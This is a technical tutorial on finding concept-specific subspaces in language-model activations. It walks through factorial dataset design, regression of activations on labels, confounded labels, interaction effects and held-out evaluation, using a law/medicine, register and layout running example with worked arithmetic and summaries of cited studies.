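# Finding concept-specific subspaces in language-model activations with factorial designs, regression and matrix decomposition

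## What a concept subspace is, and why vary several concepts at once

A concept subspace is a part of a language model's activation space that carries information about one property of a text, such as its subject matter or formality. Researchers estimate these subspaces to find out which properties of a text a model represents, and to change one property of the model's output without changing the others. Both uses require separating the properties, which is difficult because the model stores all of them in the same numbers.

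A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. A stack of layers then changes each vector based on the surrounding tokens. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations.

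Researchers often read activations from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. What an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. A model that generates text from left to right can use only the tokens up to the current one, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole text. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) read the residual stream at the last token, after every layer.

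### Directions and subspaces

The notion that a concept has a direction comes from older work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" turned out to be nearly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". The general form of the claim is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as a sum:

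activation = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + z₃a₃ + …

Each z is the value of one concept in the text, such as how formal it is, and each a is a fixed vector for that concept. The vector a is the concept's encoding direction, and the activation moves along it when only that concept changes.

One direction is enough for a concept with two values, but a concept with more values usually needs a subspace, which is the set of all linear combinations of one or more directions. For example, four subject domains have four average activations, and the differences among them span at most three dimensions. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) likewise uses a subspace with one dimension fewer than the concept's number of values.

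Not every concept fits the hypothesis in its single-direction form. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several exceptions, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. A circle still lies in a two-dimensional subspace, so an analysis that allows for more than one direction can find it. They also argue that a claim of linearity is meaningful only for a stated model, place in the model, definition of the concept and dataset. Their example is a model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. From its activations, simple classifiers could tell the player's stones from the opponent's with 99% accuracy but black stones from white with only 62 to 75%, so the activations were much more linear under the first description of the board.

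A concept such as gender may have more than one subspace. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used two methods to estimate a gender subspace in BERT, a text-encoding model from Google. A classifier could predict gender as accurately from either subspace as from the full activation. For one of the subspaces, however, gender was also easy to predict from the rest of the activation, so BERT held the information in more than one place. A subspace that predicts a concept therefore may not contain all of the model's information about it, and even one that does may also encode other concepts.

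### The difference of means

The simplest way to estimate a direction is to subtract one average from another. Take a group of formal texts and a group of casual ones, average the activations of each group at one layer and token position, and subtract:

v = average activation of formal texts − average activation of casual texts

Averaging suppresses what varies from text to text within a group, and subtracting removes what the two groups share. The result contains every average difference between the groups, and formality may be only one of them. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which applies the method to concepts such as morality, describes it as isolating an attribute by holding all other representations constant, but only the choice of texts, not the formula, can hold them constant.

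Suppose the texts come from law and medicine, and 80% of the formal texts are medical but only 20% of the casual ones are. If the effects of domain and register are additive, the formal average contains 80% of the shift from law to medicine and the casual average contains 20% of it. Subtracting the casual average from the formal one leaves the register shift plus 60% of the domain shift. More texts in the same proportions would only make the estimate of this mixture more precise. Adding v to an activation to make the output more formal will also push it towards medicine, and a casual note about a rash will score as more formal along v than an equally casual note about a lease.

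The authority direction in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) is a published example of such a mixture. It is the average shift between prompts without an endorsement and prompts in which a source endorses an answer, so it combines the presence of an endorsement with the authority of the source. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a case that is harder to diagnose. The paper fits a separate regression from activations to each of several facts about people. The regression for the year a person started work predicts birth year better than the regression for birth year does. The paper concludes that the two attributes share much of their subspace, and some of the correlations it found do exceed those among the real attributes. But people born later also start work later, and as long as the two years are correlated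 in the data, it is hard to say how much of the overlap comes from the language model.

One remedy is to use matched pairs of texts. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) pairs each ambiguous sentence with a clear one and averages the differences within pairs at every layer. A pair holds constant only what the rewriting leaves unchanged, and rewriting often changes more than the intended concept. For example, a casual version of a contract tends to lose its numbered clauses along with its formal tone. Pairs from legal texts also reveal the register shift only in legal texts.

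### Factors, levels and cells

A factorial design deals with both problems. A factor is a property that the researcher varies in the dataset, a level is one of its values, and a cell is one combination of levels. The running example has three factors with two levels each: domain (law or medicine), register (casual or formal) and shape (prose or list). That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells.

| Domain and register | Prose | List |
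|---|---|---|
| Law, casual | a message to a friend about a lease | a chatty checklist for moving out |
| Law, formal | a paragraph of a court opinion | the numbered clauses of a contract |
| Medicine, casual | a forum post about a rash | a friend's tips for getting over a cold |
| Medicine, formal | a paragraph of a journal article | a hospital's discharge instructions |

A factorial design contains every cell, and a balanced one has the same number of texts in each. With 50 texts per cell, there are 200 formal and 200 casual texts, and each group is half legal and half medical. The domain shift now contributes equally to both averages and cancels in their difference. The labels are uncorrelated, so knowing that a text is formal doesn't help predict its domain. The researcher can also estimate the domain and shape directions from the same 400 texts, without a new dataset for each concept.

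Crossing the factors also reveals interactions, which a single comparison would hide. The main effect of register is the average shift in activations with formality across both domains and both shapes. An interaction is the part of the shift that depends on another factor, as when formality moves activations further in medical texts than in legal ones.

*Beyond Language* (2026) studies whether models represent reasoning independently of its surface form. It crosses 18 concepts with 6 surface forms and uses 3 texts for each combination, 324 in total. Averaging a concept's activations over all six forms removes what is peculiar to any one of them. Averaging by form instead gives a set of form directions for comparison.

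Arora and colleagues used the approach to study interactions. Each of their prompts gives two months in which a conference takes place, names a third month, and asks for the month that is as far from the third as the second is from the first. They ran all 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 combinations of the three given months. The distance depends on the first two months jointly, so no main effect can represent it. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction between these two months closely followed the distance, and accuracy dropped when they removed that interaction around layers 15 to 17. One drawback they point out is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors.

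### Uncorrelated labels and orthogonal directions

A balanced design makes the labels uncorrelated through the way the researcher distributes texts over cells. Statisticians call such a design "orthogonal", but it does not make the model's directions orthogonal, that is, at right angles to each other. The angles between directions depend on how the model arranges concepts in its activation space, so the researcher has to measure them.

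An example with four cells shows the difference. Suppose formality shifts an activation by +r and casualness by −r, while medicine shifts it by +m and law by −m, where r and m are vectors. The dot product of two vectors, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero when they are at right angles. The dot product of the two shifts is r·m in the formal medical and casual legal cells, and −r·m in the formal legal and casual medical cells. These four values add up to zero for any r and m, even when r and m are the same vector. Arora and colleagues prove more generally that all main effects and interactions are orthogonal on average over the full set of combinations. The proof uses only the fact that each effect averages to zero over each of its factors, so the result would also hold for a model with random weights. It is therefore not evidence about whether formality and medicine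 occupy separate directions.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial sequences generated by five independent hidden processes. A model that tracked all joint states of the processes would need 242 dimensions, while one that gave each process its own subspace would need 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. To test whether the subspaces were orthogonal, they varied one process at a time and counted the dimensions it occupied. The five counts added up to 14, but the processes together filled 12 dimensions, so the subspaces were nearly but not exactly orthogonal. This is encouraging, although the processes were far simpler than anything in natural language.

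By contrast, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that the directions for two concepts in logical reasoning overlap. They built 1,280 syllogisms that cross the validity of the argument with the plausibility of its conclusion. They took a validity direction from these syllogisms and a plausibility direction from true-or-false judgements on the conclusions alone. The cosine between two directions is 0 at right angles and 1 when they point the same way. Between validity and plausibility it averaged 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 between validity and an unrelated control concept from the same vocabulary.

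Some of that overlap may come from the labels. Bertolazzi and colleagues sorted the texts by the model's own answers, which were biased toward plausible conclusions. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B answered "valid" for every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but for only 61% of those with an implausible one. It also answered "valid" for about a third of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions and 2% of those with implausible ones. The "valid" group therefore contained a surplus of plausible conclusions, whereas sorting by the true labels would have kept the balance of the original design.

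A cosine near zero also needs careful interpretation because, as Lee and colleagues note, even random concepts tend to be nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions. The angle also depends on the inner product, the rule for measuring lengths and angles. According to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), concepts that can change independently correspond to roughly orthogonal directions under an appropriate inner product, which need not be the ordinary one.

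Two concepts can be read separately even if their encoding directions aren't orthogonal, provided that the directions don't coincide. Garg and colleagues distinguish a concept's encoding direction from its reading vector, whose dot product with an activation recovers the concept's value. For register to be readable without contamination from domain, the reading vector for register must be orthogonal to the encoding direction for domain. Garg and colleagues construct cases in which many encoding directions are strongly correlated and every concept remains readable.

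### Where the tools come from, and the order of the steps

The main statistical method is analysis of variance, which Ronald Fisher described in the 1920s as a way to trace variation in experimental results to several causes at once. Its basic form handles one measurement per case, such as the yield of a plot of land, but an activation consists of thousands. Chemometricians, who apply statistics to chemical data, had the same problem with spectra, which give hundreds of related readings per sample, and they developed a method called ASCA. Neuroscientists developed demixed PCA for a similar purpose, after recording many neurons at once while both the stimulus and the animal's decision varied.

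For language models the work proceeds in this order:

1. Design a dataset that contains every combination of levels, in equal numbers where possible.
2. Regress the activations on the labels, which gives a fitted shift for each main effect and interaction.
3. Decompose the fitted shifts of each factor into the few directions that span its subspace.
4. Measure the overlap between the subspaces by the angles between them, and compare it with what chance would produce.
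5. Probe each subspace with simple classifiers to find out which concepts one can read inside it and outside it.
6. Intervene on the running model by replacing or deleting the part of an activation that lies in a subspace, and record how the output changes.
7. Correct for overlap where the earlier steps have found it, for example by removing one concept along a slant that spares another.

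## Designing the dataset

If two properties always change together in the texts, no later analysis can separate their effects on the activations. Separating concepts therefore depends mostly on the design of the dataset.

### Factors and levels

One factor is the concept of interest, and the others should be the properties most likely to change along with it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) studies whether Llama-3.1-8B represents the difference between a test and an ordinary user's request. Test prompts usually look like benchmark questions, with fixed templates and lettered options, so Devbunova crossed context (test or user) with format (benchmark or free-form). She first trained a probe, a simple classifier on activations, using only benchmark-format tests and free-form user prompts. It labelled 94.5% of benchmark-format user prompts as tests. A probe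 trained on all four combinations mislabelled 7.2% of them.

Each level needs a definition that applies the same way to every text. Two levels of register are enough to estimate a direction, but they can't show whether neutral texts lie between formal and casual ones. Adding a neutral level would show this and raise the number of cells from 8 to 12.

In the running example, one set of texts for the eight cells could look like this, with a slash for each line break:

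| Domain and register | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Law, casual | Hey, for court on Monday just bring your lease, get there early and don't talk to your landlord beforehand. | Hey, for court on Monday just: / - bring your lease / - get there early / - don't talk to your landlord beforehand. |
| Law, formal | For the hearing on Monday, the tenant must bring the lease, arrive early and refrain from contacting the landlord beforehand. | For the hearing on Monday, the tenant must: / - bring the lease / - arrive early / - refrain from contacting the landlord beforehand. |
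| Medicine, casual | Hey, for your blood test on Monday just bring your pills, get there early and don't eat anything beforehand. | Hey, for your blood test on Monday just: / - bring your pills / - get there early / - don't eat anything beforehand. |
| Medicine, formal | For the blood test on Monday, the patient must bring all current medication, arrive early and refrain from eating beforehand. | For the blood test on Monday, the patient must: / - bring all current medication / - arrive early / - refrain from eating beforehand. |

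These eight texts are versions of one item, which is the content they share. Here the item is an outline: bring something, arrive early, avoid something. All eight versions have 18 to 20 words and end in the same word. But they differ in more than the three factors, because the casual versions are commands to the reader and the formal ones are statements about a third person. If every item followed this pattern, the register direction would include the difference between commands and statements, so other items should contain casual statements and formal commands.

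### Full and fractional crossing

With two levels per factor, a full design needs 8 cells for three factors, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. A fractional design keeps only some of the cells, which makes certain effects indistinguishable from each other.

Suppose a researcher keeps four of the eight cells: casual legal lists, formal legal prose, casual medical prose and formal medical lists. Each level still occurs in two cells, and no two factors are correlated. But the lists are now exactly the casual legal and formal medical texts. Let lists shift an activation by +s and prose by −s. Let an interaction between domain and register add +i to casual legal and formal medical texts, and −i to the other two combinations. The main effects of domain and register cancel, which leaves

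average of lists − average of prose = 2s + 2i

The data contain only this sum, so the interaction would produce an apparent layout direction even if layout had no effect. Statisticians call two effects aliased when the data can't separate them. In the same four cells, the register effect is aliased with the interaction of domain and layout, and the domain effect with the interaction of register and layout. In the full design, i cancels out of the layout estimate because each combination of domain and register occurs equally often as prose and as a list.

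With more factors, using only a fraction of the cells can cause less serious aliasing. For five factors, a set of 16 cells can alias each main effect only with a four-way interaction and each two-way interaction only with a three-way one. The researcher then has to assume that the three-way and four-way interactions are small. Assuming that two-way interactions are small is riskier, because in the month task of Arora and colleagues, one of them carried the distance that the model needed.

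*TCARD* (2026) uses a much smaller fraction to study how parts of a prompt affect accuracy on maths problems. Every prompt contains exactly 3 of 15 optional components, such as a role or worked examples. Each design runs 21 of the 455 possible combinations, always on the same 200 problems. Twenty-one runs are too few to separate the effects of the components from their 105 possible pairwise interactions. And because every prompt has 3 components, adding one always means removing another, so the runs only show each component's effect relative to the others.

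Fully crossing three two-level factors takes only eight cells, so there is little reason to leave any out. Varying one factor at a time would take four, but the resulting dataset would contain no information about interactions.

### Items as the unit of replication

Fifty items in eight versions each make 400 texts, but these are not 400 independent observations, because the particular content of an item affects all of its versions. Subtracting the activations for an item's casual versions from those for its formal ones removes some of this shared effect. The effect of formality can still differ between items. For example, it may change the activations for instructions more than those for complaints.

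For one coordinate of the activation, let V be the variance of this response between items, and E the variance between versions of the same item that the factors don't explain. With J items, each in n formal and n casual versions, the variance of the estimated register shift is

(V + 2E/n) / J

If V = E = 1, 50 items with four formal and four casual versions each give a variance of 0.030. Doubling the number of versions per item lowers it to 0.025, while doubling the number of items lowers it to 0.015, and both changes produce 800 texts. With 50 items, adding more versions can't bring the variance below 0.020.

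A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on many samples drawn with replacement from the data, should draw whole items with all their versions. Splits into training and test data should also keep all versions of an item together. Otherwise a classifier could get the domain of a test text right because the same blood test appeared in a training text.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) gives an example of this mistake. It measures how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a code model, respond to Python elements such as the `for` loop. For each element, Wilam's prompt generator drew eight basic forms from a larger family and placed each form in 90 different surroundings, giving 720 prompts. A second set used the same forms in new surroundings. The two sets gave nearly identical results, with a median cosine of 0.986, but their small disagreement measured only the effect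 of the surroundings. When Wilam used this disagreement as the unit of noise, the corrected agreement exceeded 1, the highest possible value, for about 150 of 188 elements. Wilam therefore resamples the eight basic forms. Eight forms are still a small sample, and the intervals for 33 elements remained too narrow.

There is no standard number of items. One way to choose is to add items until estimates from two separate halves agree, a check that *One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes for pairs of edited texts. Adding versions of the same items can make the estimates look stable too early. In Wilam's data, a median of 56 prompts was enough to reproduce the result from all 720 with a cosine of 0.99, but all the prompts used the same eight forms.

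### A published design with 16 cells

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, built a full crossing of four factors. The items are 14 questions: four on arithmetic, three on logic, four on factual recall and three on linguistics. Eleven have a yes-or-no or true-or-false answer, and three are multiple choice. Each question appears in 16 versions, which cross these factors at two levels each:

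- the wording of the question (paraphrase)
- the wording of the instruction that limits the answer
- a preamble of irrelevant clutter
- an instruction about the output format

The dataset has 14 × 16 = 224 prompts. All versions of a question have the same meaning and correct answer. One version of "Is 2 + 2 equal to 4?" continues with "Output exactly one word", and another with "Your response should be a single word from the following options". Guda recorded the final token's activation at every layer of 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

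The prompts would support a regression with all four main effects and their interactions, but Guda used them mainly to analyse variance. For each prompt, the analysis removes the direction associated with the token the model is about to predict. It then applies principal component analysis, without the factor labels, to find the directions along which the remaining activations vary most. Finally, it tests whether versions of the same question are more similar to each other than to other questions. Paraphrase is the only factor whose separate effect appears in the geometric results. The standardised size of that effect was at most 0.063 in eight instruction-tuned models and up to 0.26 in the corresponding base models.

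Guda describes the subspace with the most variance as tracking surface form, and the next one as encoding which question the prompt contains. Yet the first subspace separates the questions more clearly than the second in nearly every model. A regression on the labels could resolve this apparent inconsistency by showing how much of the variance in each subspace comes from each factor and how much from the question. The sample size for these estimates would be 14 questions, not 224 prompts. The paraphrase effect would also be hard to interpret, since a rewording can change something different in every question.

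### Layer and token position

Recording activations from every layer at one token position takes little storage. For 400 texts, Llama-3.1-8B produces 400 × 32 × 4,096 numbers, about 52 million, which take up roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes each. Recording every layer also lets the researcher choose a layer later. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026), which also crosses two attributes in each dataset, records activations from all layers at the last token of the prompt.

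The token position is harder to choose. *PoolBench* (2026) notes that BERT is trained to represent the whole text at one position, but models that generate text from left to right have no such position. Researchers mostly use the last token or the mean over all tokens. They can also take the maximum of each coordinate over the tokens, which emphasises signals that occur in only a few places but is sensitive to outliers.

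The evidence doesn't favour one option for all concepts. The mean worked better than the last token in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), where the concept was the language of the text. The paper attributes this to punctuation and other incidental features at the end of a text. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) got the best results from the last token for environmental content and from the maximum for social and governance content. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum did worse than the last token in every comparison. But the directions were estimated from last-token activations, so the comparison doesn't show how a direction estimated from all tokens would do.

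Even vectors from neighbouring token positions can differ in how reliably they steer a model. Chat models use special tokens to mark the start and end of a header before each turn. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026), vectors from the opening marker steered a model towards a given mood about 73% of the time, and vectors from the closing marker did so 99% of the time.

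In the running example, the last token is useful because it can be identical in all eight cells. A mean over tokens depends partly on which tokens the text contains, so a list's hyphens and line breaks would affect it directly, even if the model represented nothing more general about layout. Storing both the last-token activation and the mean makes it possible to compare them.

### Nuisance differences

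A nuisance is a property outside the design that differs between the levels of a factor. Length is a common nuisance. Devbunova's test prompts had a median length of 248 characters, and the user prompts had a median of 113. To remove the difference, Devbunova divided the test prompts into 30 length bins and sampled the same number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 of each. This matched the lengths of only two of the four cells. The user prompts in benchmark format were slightly longer, and the free-form tests were shorter. For activations, counting tokens is better than counting characters because the number of tokens determines the position of the last token.

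Two prompts can end in different tokens that look the same. In Wilam's prompts, an indented `for` and a `for` at the start of a line are separate tokens, and the model's input vectors for them have a cosine similarity of only 0.056. Comparing token IDs rather than visible characters reveals such differences. A simple remedy is to end every text with the same short phrase. For example, the samples Guda gives from the 224 question prompts all end with "Final answer:".

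Vocabulary can't be matched completely, because medical texts need medical words, but the researcher can use many topics so that no single word marks the domain. Whether to match punctuation depends on how the researcher defines each concept. Line breaks are part of what makes a text a list, but extra exclamation marks in the casual texts may not be part of what the researcher means by register.

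Matching can also fail without anyone noticing, so the researcher should measure the finished texts. Wilam's generator was supposed to keep the accompanying code similar between prompts that contained a Python statement and control prompts that contained only its keyword. The design allowed the share of prompts with any accompanying element to differ by up to 0.15. For the eight statements concerned, the largest difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Correcting this mismatch for the `with` statement changed the result 5.5 times as much as redrawing the surroundings did.

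If a nuisance variable is hard to match, the researcher can record it for every text and include it in the regression. Sood also recommends checking whether the estimated direction tracks changes in length, sentiment, topic or perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text.

### Checking the labels

Researchers often have a language model write the texts, and it doesn't always follow the instructions. Simple programs can catch some failures, such as a list without line breaks. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) generates prompts meant to describe a concept without naming it, and automatically discards incomplete pairs and any prompt that mentions the concept or the answer.

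A less obvious error occurred when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote user prompts as multiple-choice questions for Devbunova and sometimes filled in the answer. The first probe labelled 55 to 70% of the rewritten prompts as tests before Devbunova removed these answers and 94 to 95% afterwards, so the answers had hidden part of the effect of format.

Register is a matter of judgement, so raters shouldn't know the intended labels. They should rate every text on all three factors, because a rewrite meant to change register may also change layout. A second language model can do most of the rating if people check a sample.

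The effect of errors in the texts depends on which cells they fall in as well as how many there are. If 10% of the texts in every cell have the wrong register, the estimated register shift shrinks to 80% of its true size but keeps its direction. If instead half of the casual medical texts come out formal and all other texts are correct, 75% of the medical texts are formal but only 50% of the legal ones, so the domain direction contains a quarter of the register shift.

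When one version of an item fails the check, the researcher should repair it or discard the whole item, since discarding single texts would unbalance the design. The check should be based on the text, not on the answers of the model under study. Sorting by the model's answers introduced a surplus of plausible conclusions in the study by Bertolazzi and colleagues.

### Unnatural cells and natural text

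Some combinations of factor levels are rare outside the dataset. Few people write a contract's numbered clauses in casual language, for example, and a model's activations may reflect how unusual such a text is. Because only some cells contain unusual text, this effect would look like an interaction between the factors. Comparing perplexity across cells helps detect the problem.

Devbunova faced two such cells. Many user prompts make no sense as multiple-choice questions, so Devbunova rewrote only the suitable ones. This avoids absurd texts, but it can give that cell a different mix of topics from the free-form cell unless the unsuitable prompts are removed from both. Free-form tests were hard to find, so Devbunova substituted the opening turns of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark. As a result, both test cells come from benchmarks and both user cells come from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot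 conversations. The probe with the 7.2% error rate may therefore have learned to distinguish the sources rather than the contexts.

If a cell is impossible to fill, the researcher can redefine a level or leave the cell empty. An empty cell makes the highest-order interaction impossible to estimate, and cells of unequal size require a correction in the regression.

Rewrites also differ from natural text more generally. Minimal pairs change as little as possible besides the concept, which removes many nuisance variables, but results from a few templates may hold only for those templates. Natural texts are more varied, but their properties are correlated. As a compromise, Wilam fixes the element under study and draws its surroundings at the frequencies found in 253,398 real Python files. Changing those frequencies moved the results by a median of 2.34 times the difference between two sets with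 the same frequencies.

In the running example, we could use the rewritten items for estimation and then real court opinions, forum posts and discharge instructions for testing. The test texts don't need to be balanced, although imbalance would make a failure harder to explain.

### Held-out items and levels

Researchers should set some items aside before they look at any activations. Choosing a layer, a token position or a number of dimensions fits the analysis to the items used for the choice, so results on those items will look too good. A useful design therefore splits the items into three sets, one for estimating the subspaces, one for making these choices and one for the final test.

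*Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) used this arrangement with a 2 × 2 × 2 design. The prompts assign a colour to each of two people, such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and ask about one of them. The factors are the first colour, the second colour and the person asked about. The eight versions with the same pair of names form one group. Shu used 128 groups for training, 32 for development and 64 for testing, with different names in each set. A direction estimated from the training groups for the interaction between the two colours accounted for 80 to 89% of that interaction's squared size in the test groups, across the three models.

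New names are a fairly easy test because the colours and sentence templates stayed the same. In one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shu found that the same vector had opposite effects on the model's choices in two kinds of prompt with different answer words. A direction that works on new items can therefore still fail on new wordings or tasks.

With 50 items, the researcher could use 30 for estimation, 10 for analysis choices and 10 for the final test. The researcher should also hold out some levels of the factors, or some forms of those levels. For example, criminal law, surgery and numbered lists could appear only in the test items. Holding out numbered lists would test whether the shape direction represents lists in general or only hyphens at the start of a line.

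## Regressing activations on the concept labels

A regression on the recorded activations estimates how much each factor shifts them. It estimates all the shifts together, so it can correct for correlated labels and measure interactions between factors. A difference of means estimates the shift for one factor at a time and is reliable only if the other factors are balanced.

### The regression model

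The model is

H = 1μᵀ + XB + E

For N texts, K numbers per activation and p columns of labels, the symbols have these meanings:

- H is the N × K matrix of activations, with one text in each row.
- 1 is a column of N ones, and μ is a vector of K numbers, so 1μᵀ adds the same baseline activation to every row.
- X is the N × p matrix of labels, written as numbers.
- B is the p × K matrix of coefficients. Each row is a vector in activation space, the estimated effect of one label column.
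- E is the N × K matrix of residuals, which contain everything the labels don't explain, such as the content of an item.

The least-squares estimates are the μ and B that minimize the sum of the squared entries of E. Each coordinate of the activation has its own regression on the same labels. Llama-3.1-8B therefore requires 4,096 regressions, but each has only p + 1 unknowns, so 400 texts are enough for a handful of label columns. If every column of X averages to zero, the estimate of B is (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀH.

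For a factor with two levels, the usual codes are −1 and +1. In a balanced design the label columns then average to zero and are uncorrelated, so XᵀX is N times the identity matrix and the estimate simplifies to XᵀH/N. For register, the coefficient is the sum of the formal activations minus the sum of the casual ones, divided by N. This is half the difference between the formal and casual means, so a change from casual to formal moves the activation by twice the coefficient.

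Codes of 0 and 1 give the whole difference instead of half, but they make the baseline μ the prediction for the cell with all zeros. If the model includes interactions, the register coefficient also becomes the shift within that cell's domain and layout, such as legal prose, instead of the average shift.

A factor with L levels needs L − 1 columns. With a neutral level added, register could be coded as (1, 0) for casual, (0, 1) for neutral and (−1, −1) for formal. In a balanced design, the two coefficients are then the casual mean minus the grand mean and the neutral mean minus the grand mean. The formal effect is minus the sum of the other two. A single column with the codes −1, 0 and +1 would force the fitted neutral mean to lie exactly halfway between the other two, even if the actual mean lies elsewhere. With several levels, the effects may point in different directions, and a singular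 value decomposition can find the subspace they span.

### A running example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have only three coordinates and that there is no noise. Let d be −1 for law and +1 for medicine, r be −1 for casual and +1 for formal, and s be −1 for prose and +1 for lists. The activations are

h = d(2, 0, 0) + r(1, 1, 0) + s(0, 0, 1)

which gives these eight cell means:

| Domain and register | Prose | List |
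|---|---|---|
| Law, casual | (−3, −1, −1) | (−3, −1, 1) |
| Law, formal | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| Medicine, casual | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 1) |
| Medicine, formal | (3, 1, −1) | (3, 1, 1) |

The four formal cells average to (1, 1, 0) and the four casual cells to (−1, −1, 0). Half the difference between these averages is (1, 1, 0), which is the register effect in the formula. The same calculation gives (2, 0, 0) for domain and (0, 0, 1) for shape.

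The cosine between the domain and register directions is 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees, although the labels are uncorrelated.

### Confounded labels

Now suppose that 75% of the 200 formal texts and 25% of the 200 casual texts are medical, while layout stays balanced. The average of d is then 0.5 among the formal texts and −0.5 among the casual ones. The formal mean is therefore (1, 1, 0) + 0.5(2, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0), and the casual mean is (−2, −1, 0). Half the difference between them is (2, 1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the domain direction. An analyst who relied on the difference of means would overestimate how similarly the model represents domain and register.

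The correlation between the two labels is 0.5, so each difference of means contains half of the other factor's effect:

naive register direction = (1, 1, 0) + 0.5(2, 0, 0) = (2, 1, 0)

naive domain direction = (2, 0, 0) + 0.5(1, 1, 0) = (2.5, 0.5, 0)

A joint regression on both labels solves these two equations. Subtracting half of the naive domain direction from the naive register direction leaves (0.75, 0.75, 0), which is 75% of the register effect, and dividing by 0.75 gives the full effect, (1, 1, 0). The regression can separate register from domain because both domains still contain formal and casual texts. Among the medical texts alone, half the difference between formal and casual activations is also (1, 1, 0).

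The correction makes the estimates less precise. If the residuals are independent, a correlation of ρ between two labels multiplies the variance of their coefficients by 1/(1 − ρ²). For ρ = 0.5 the factor is 1.33, so the 400 texts give estimates only as precise as 300 balanced texts would. If 95% of the formal texts and 5% of the casual texts were medical, ρ would be 0.9 and the 400 texts would be equivalent to only 76 balanced ones. If the labels are perfectly correlated, the regression has no unique solution.

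Regression also corrects only for properties that have a column in X, so an unmatched nuisance variable such as length needs its own.

### Interactions

To represent an interaction between two factors, the researcher adds the product of their label columns to X as a new column. Suppose the running example has the extra term dr(0, 0.5, 0). The register effect is then (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0.5, 0) = (1, 1.5, 0) in medicine and (1, 1, 0) − (0, 0.5, 0) = (1, 0.5, 0) in law. The main effect is still (1, 1, 0), the average of the two, but register does not have exactly this effect in either domain. The angle between the two domain-specific effects is about 30 degrees.

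With all interactions included, X has seven columns: d, r, s, dr, ds, rs and drs. Their seven coefficient vectors and μ make eight unknown vectors for eight cells, so the fitted values are the cell means.

An interaction can be larger than the main effects. For the prompts that assign colours to two people, Shu calculated the interaction's share by dividing its squared length by the sum of the squared lengths of the interaction and the two main effects. Across the three models, this share rose from 9–22% in an early layer to 49–82% in a middle layer. In a comparison task on grammatical number, it stayed below 10% in every layer examined.

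Let A be the main effect of one person's colour and I the interaction. Changing this colour moves the activation by 2(A + I) or 2(A − I), depending on the other person's colour. The dot product of these two shifts is 4(‖A‖² − ‖I‖²), which is negative if the interaction is longer than the main effect. In the middle layers, the cosine between the two shifts was −0.38 in GPT-2 Small, −0.82 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.60 in Llama-3.2-1B. The same change of colour therefore moves the activation in opposing directions in different prompts, so a single direction for "this person is red" would be misleading.

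Noise complicates such comparisons because it adds to the squared length of every estimated effect. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by splitting the data in half, estimating each effect in each half and taking the dot product of the two estimates. Independent noise in the two halves cancels on average, which leaves the squared length of the true effect.

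They studied words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb, in six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their analysis separates the effect of the word, the effect of the class, and the interaction between them, which is the part specific to a combination such as "walk" as a verb. For nouns and verbs, the interaction made up 10 to 25% of the total and the class effect only 4 to 8%. For subjects and objects, the interaction and the class effect were about equally large. The interaction was almost absent in the input embeddings and grew in later layers.

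The interaction also contained information about the class. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared noun–verb direction and trained a separate classifier for each word. In the largest model of each family, these classifiers still distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 90% and 94% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The main effect of a concept can therefore miss much of what the model represents about it.

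A small interaction in the activations may not reflect one in the language. Houghton and colleagues also trained simple networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between word and class. On those languages, networks with a nonlinear activation function developed a detectable interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. The interaction's median share was 0.6% in the widest networks. A large interaction is therefore better evidence that the language has one than an interaction that is merely detectable.

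### When the effects simply add up

In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) call a set of vectors decomposable if each vector is a sum of one term per factor, with no interactions. They state that a set is decomposable if and only if the difference between any two of its vectors does not depend on the levels they share. In the running example, formal minus casual must be the same vector in legal prose, legal lists, medical prose and medical lists, and the same must hold for the other factors. The extra term dr(0, 0.5, 0) violates this condition.

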